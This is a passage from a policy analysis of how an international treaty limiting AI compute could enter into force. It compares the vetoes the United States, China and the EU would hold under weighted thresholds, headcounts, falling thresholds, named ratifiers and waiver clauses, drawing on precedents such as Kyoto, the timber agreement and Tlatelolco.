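This result depends much more on the invented shares than the result for the cap, because under the square-root rule a group has more total weight when its members are counted separately. If the EU's 27 members ratified separately and held equal shares of its compute, their combined weight would rise from 2.4 to 12.7. The United States would then have a veto only at thresholds above 72.9 percent, so it would lose its veto at 67 percent. An uneven split would raise the combined weight by less, but governments would still have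 a reason to insist on separate counting, and a real treaty would have many more small parties than the example.

If the United States refused to ratify under a 50 percent threshold with square-root weights, China and the EU would each hold a veto, because the remaining states could lose only one small state and still reach the threshold. At 67 or 80 percent, neither a cap nor square-root weights would give the United States much reason to ratify quickly, since it could still wait for a better offer.

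### Counting only the other states' compute

A more direct rule leaves American compute out of the calculation. The treaty would take effect once states with a set percentage of the remaining 28 points had ratified. The United States could still ratify, but its ratification would not count toward the threshold.

Other states can then hold a veto. China has 10 of the 28 points, or 35.7 percent, which gives it a veto at any threshold above 64.3 percent. The EU has 21.4 percent, which gives it a veto above 78.6 percent. No state has a veto at a 50 percent threshold, China has one at 67 percent, and both China and the EU have one at 80 percent. The EU's margin at 80 percent is less than half a point of world compute, so a small revision of the shares could remove its veto.

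The narrower count enlarges China's share, just as Kyoto's count of industrialised countries enlarged Russia's. In the compute example, China holds a tenth of the world's chips but would decide whether a treaty without the United States could take effect, and it has the strongest reason of the six states to refuse one. With a 67 percent threshold, the treaty might take effect when the ratifying states held only 19 percent of world compute.

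### Mixed weights from the climate conventions

Researchers who study the UN climate convention have proposed weights that combine several quantities. Wegner (2013), in *Voting Power in Environmental Policy Making*, a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, combines population, GDP, payments to the convention's budget, a score for environmental performance and an equal share for every state. The formula comes in three versions, which give these shares of the vote:

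| Weighting | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five factors at 20 percent | 9.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Payments and environmental performance at 35 percent each, the others at 10 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Population and GDP at 35 percent each, the others at 10 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 10.6 |

No state comes near a veto at the two-thirds majority that Wegner assumes. If a compute treaty weighted the five factors equally and added compute as a sixth, the United States would have 19.9 percent of the weight on the thesis's figures, just short of a veto at an 80 percent threshold.

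However, the thesis counts the EU both as a party and through its member states, which inflates the world totals and lowers everyone else's share. The thesis gives the United States 20.6 percent of world GDP, although the accompanying text puts the figure above 30 percent. Removing the EU's separate entry raises the American weight in the six-factor formula to about 21 percent, which restores the US veto at an 80 percent threshold. At a 67 percent threshold, the United States has no veto with or without this correction.

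With these weights, the states other than the United States and China would hold about 72 percent of the votes but 18 percent of the compute. They could meet a 67 percent threshold and bring the treaty into force without either country. The mixed formula therefore suits a convention that takes decisions on many subjects better than a clause meant to ensure that the large chip holders have joined.

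A formula that weights all six factors equally would also be hard to negotiate. Wegner cites earlier work on UN voting reform in which wealthy members were expected to demand more than an equal weight for their budget contributions. The United States would presumably demand the same for compute. If compute made up more than about 36 percent of the formula and the other five factors split the rest equally, the United States would regain its veto at a 67 percent threshold. The thesis describes a proposal to start with equal weights and revise them after about fifteen years, but that may be too slow for an AI treaty.

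Power indices don't settle the choice of formula. For decisions on deforestation with equal factors, one of the two indices in the thesis ranks the United States first and Afghanistan last among fifteen selected countries, while the other ranks Afghanistan first. Both indices group countries with similar interests, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which countries need more weight.

Le Tensorer and Merlin advise raising the threshold to spread power, but their advice does not carry over to compute. The American share is so large that a higher threshold gives other states influence without removing any veto.

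### A second route through a large headcount

An either-or clause lets the treaty take effect when it meets either of two conditions. In the seven-state example, these might be ratification by states with 67 percent of compute or by any five states. No single state has a veto, because the other six can meet the headcount without it. To block the treaty, the United States would need two other states to refuse as well.

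Of the 128 possible combinations of ratifiers, 71 bring the treaty into force, and the United States is critical to 57 of those. Its power to prevent action therefore falls only from 1 to 0.80. It can still bring the treaty into force alone by the compute route.

The EU and the four small states could meet the five-party headcount with 18 percent of compute between them. With 190 real states, governments that own hardly any chips and give up nothing by joining could meet a headcount of 100. Drafters could count only states above a minimum share of compute, but if that left only a handful of eligible states, each of them might become necessary for entry into force.

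The United States gains less by waiting under this rule. In the earlier invented example, the highest price it could demand falls from 500 to 360, assuming that the others would go ahead without it. China might delay ratifying because it fears that a hundred small states would bring the treaty into force and bind China before the United States joined. China could ratify safely only if it was confident that the headcount would not be reached, and in that case the headcount would put no pressure on the United States.

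### Thresholds that fall with time

The entry-into-force clause of the International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 loosens in stages. It sets separate conditions for countries that produce tropical timber and countries that import it (FCDO, 2013).

| Stage | Producers needed | Importers needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 February 2008 | 12, with 60 percent of producers' votes | 10, with 60 percent of 2005 imports | Full entry into force |
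| The following six months, if the first condition was not met | 10, with 50 percent | 7, with 50 percent | Provisional entry into force |
| If neither was met by 1 September 2008 | Governments that had joined or agreed to apply it provisionally | The same | A meeting to decide whether to start among themselves, "in whole or in part" |

At least among the producers, the lower threshold did not remove a veto, because no single state had one. Brazil had the most votes, 157 out of 1,000, and a blocking group needed 401. Even Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia together had only 393.

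It also did not produce a quick start. According to the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006*, the agreement entered into force on 7 December 2011, almost six years after its adoption, under the original 60 percent conditions. Governments kept the previous agreement running in the meantime, so they lost little by waiting. Parties to a first AI treaty would have no older one to rely on, which might make them more willing to use a fallback.

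Lowering a compute threshold from 60 to 50 percent would leave the American veto intact. Lowering it from 80 to 67 would leave other states worse off, because the United States would no longer need a partner to meet it. If the threshold started at 80 percent and fell by 10 points a year, the United States could meet it alone within ten months and would keep its veto for more than five years. A single drop would work better, say from 80 to 25 percent after two years.

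The fixed date limits what the United States can gain by waiting. In the invented example, the others could start without it after two years and gain 14 a year for the remaining eight, or 112 in total. At the beginning, they would therefore pay at most 388 for its ratification, compared with 500 under a permanent veto. Their bargaining position would improve as the date approached.

A two-year delay could still make the treaty harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to look for chip clusters a ninth as large after two years. The estimate is an average, and a single breakthrough could bring two years' worth of that decline at once.

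The drop also affects states that ratify early. A Chinese government that ratified under the 80 percent rule, confident that the treaty could not bind it without the United States, would lose that assurance after two years. Unless the clause let it withdraw before then or reject the lower threshold, it would have good reason to delay ratifying until the threshold had dropped.

### Naming the required states

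Drafters who want particular states in the treaty can name them as required ratifiers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Naming the United States and China would give each of them a veto over entry into force, whatever share of compute the treaty required.

With an open list, governments cannot argue about how to calculate H100-equivalents or when to count them, and an unnamed state cannot become decisive because another drops out, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol. Negotiators would also have to defend each veto in public, rather than discover later that the compute shares had created one.

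The drawback of naming states is that a named state keeps its veto even if its share of compute falls, until the parties change the text. By contrast, a clause with an 80 percent threshold and updated shares would end the American veto if the American share fell below 20 percent. This hardly matters for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

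Long lists of required ratifiers are much riskier than short ones, as the nuclear test-ban treaty's list of 44 states has shown. If an AI treaty named every country with a large planned data centre, it could give a dozen governments a veto to trade for concessions. It would also encourage each of them to wait for the others to ratify first.

### Letting willing states go first

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, avoided a single-state veto without lowering its demanding conditions for entry into force. These included ratification of a protocol by all the nuclear powers and inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any signatory can waive the conditions "wholly or in part" by a declaration, according to the text reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore. The treaty then takes effect for that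 state as soon as it deposits the declaration, or once any conditions it has not waived are met.

The treaty opened for signature in February 1967 and entered into force in April 1969, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* reports that it was in force for 23 states by January 1989, although some eligible states had not ratified. Brazil and Chile ratified without using the waiver, so the treaty did not bind them until 1994. Cuba was the last to ratify, in October 2002, so without the waiver the 23 states would have waited more than thirty years.

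In a compute treaty with an 80 percent threshold, a similar clause would leave the American veto in place for any state that did not waive the threshold. The EU and the small states could sign waivers and bind each other at once, while China could ratify without a waiver and wait. No government would have to delay ratification for fear that others might bring the treaty into force too soon. Under a low threshold or an either-or clause, each government has to guess what the others will do.

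Waivers reduce American bargaining power only if important states use them. If all six other states used them, the American price in the invented example would again be at most 360. If China declined, the remaining five would have a treaty covering 18 percent of compute, worth 9 a year, and the maximum price would be 410. China loses nothing under the clause and has no reason to go first.

Waiving the conditions for entry into force was easier under Tlatelolco, because the states that did so gave up weapons they did not have and the nuclear powers gained no new advantage over them. If China waived the conditions of an AI treaty, it would have to stop its largest training runs while its main competitor continued. States that waived the conditions would also need to know how the treaty's trade rules applied, because the draft on the If Anyone Builds It site discourages chip sales to non-parties,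 and the United States would not yet have joined when the treaty took effect for the first few states.

Drafters could get round this by letting willing states bring the treaty into force "in whole or in part", as the timber agreement does. Those states could start with the parts that do not put them at a disadvantage, such as chip registers and mutual inspection, and leave limits on training until the United States had joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes stages, from confidence-building and transparency to the full agreement. Its stages would depend on political will, though, and a waiver clause would let some states move to the next stage before others. States took a similar approach to tariffs by applying the GATT provisionally, and that looser arrangement became permanent. Drafters could make that less likely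 by setting an end date for partial application.

### The case for keeping the veto

The American veto protects other states from having to restrain themselves while the country with the most chips does not. This protection matters most to China, whose companies compete at the frontier. The small states in the example would probably lose little by accepting a limit, since they could not afford the restricted training runs anyway. A rule that removed the veto would therefore do least for China, whose ratification matters most after the American one.

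The United States may also be unwilling to join a treaty without the veto. The United Nations Charter could not take effect until the United States and the four other permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, and the Senate approved it in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The Treaty of Versailles, which created the League of Nations, needed ratification only by Germany and three of the five principal Allied powers. It took effect in January 1920 without the United States, which never joined the League.

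These two cases are weak evidence, because the Senate objected to Versailles mainly over what the League might oblige the United States to do, and the Charter's more important concession was a permanent veto in the Security Council. But an American government would probably find it easier to negotiate a treaty that could not enter into force without its ratification than one designed to pressure it. If it walked out because of the entry-into-force clause, removing its veto would have left the treaty without 72 percent of the compute.

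Neither argument requires a veto over what willing states do among themselves. A waiver protects China as well as the ordinary veto does, because the treaty binds China early only if China agrees. The United States loses little, since other governments could always sign a separate treaty. It would lose some bargaining power and might object to the others writing the first inspection rules, but it could still decide whether the full treaty took effect.

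An 80 percent threshold with a waiver limited to registers and inspections therefore looks like the best of these designs for a treaty that restricts training. But it does nothing to bring in the United States if its government is content to stay out. A falling threshold puts more pressure on that government but might keep China out too.

The table lists the states that hold a veto under each rule before any state has ratified or refused. It uses the seven-state example except for the mixed weights, which are based on the corrected figures from Wegner's thesis.

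| Rule | 50 percent | 67 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compute shares | United States | United States | United States |
| Weights capped at 25 points | None | United States | United States |
| Square-root weights | None | United States | United States |
| Only compute outside the United States counts | None | China | China, EU |
| Compute as one of six equal factors | None | None | United States |
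| Compute threshold, or any five of the seven parties | None | None | None |
| Threshold falls to 25 percent after two years | United States, for two years | United States, for two years | United States, for two years |
| Compute threshold, with the United States and China also named | United States, China | United States, China | United States, China |
| Compute threshold with a waiver | United States, except over states that waive | United States, except over states that waive | United States, except over states that waive |
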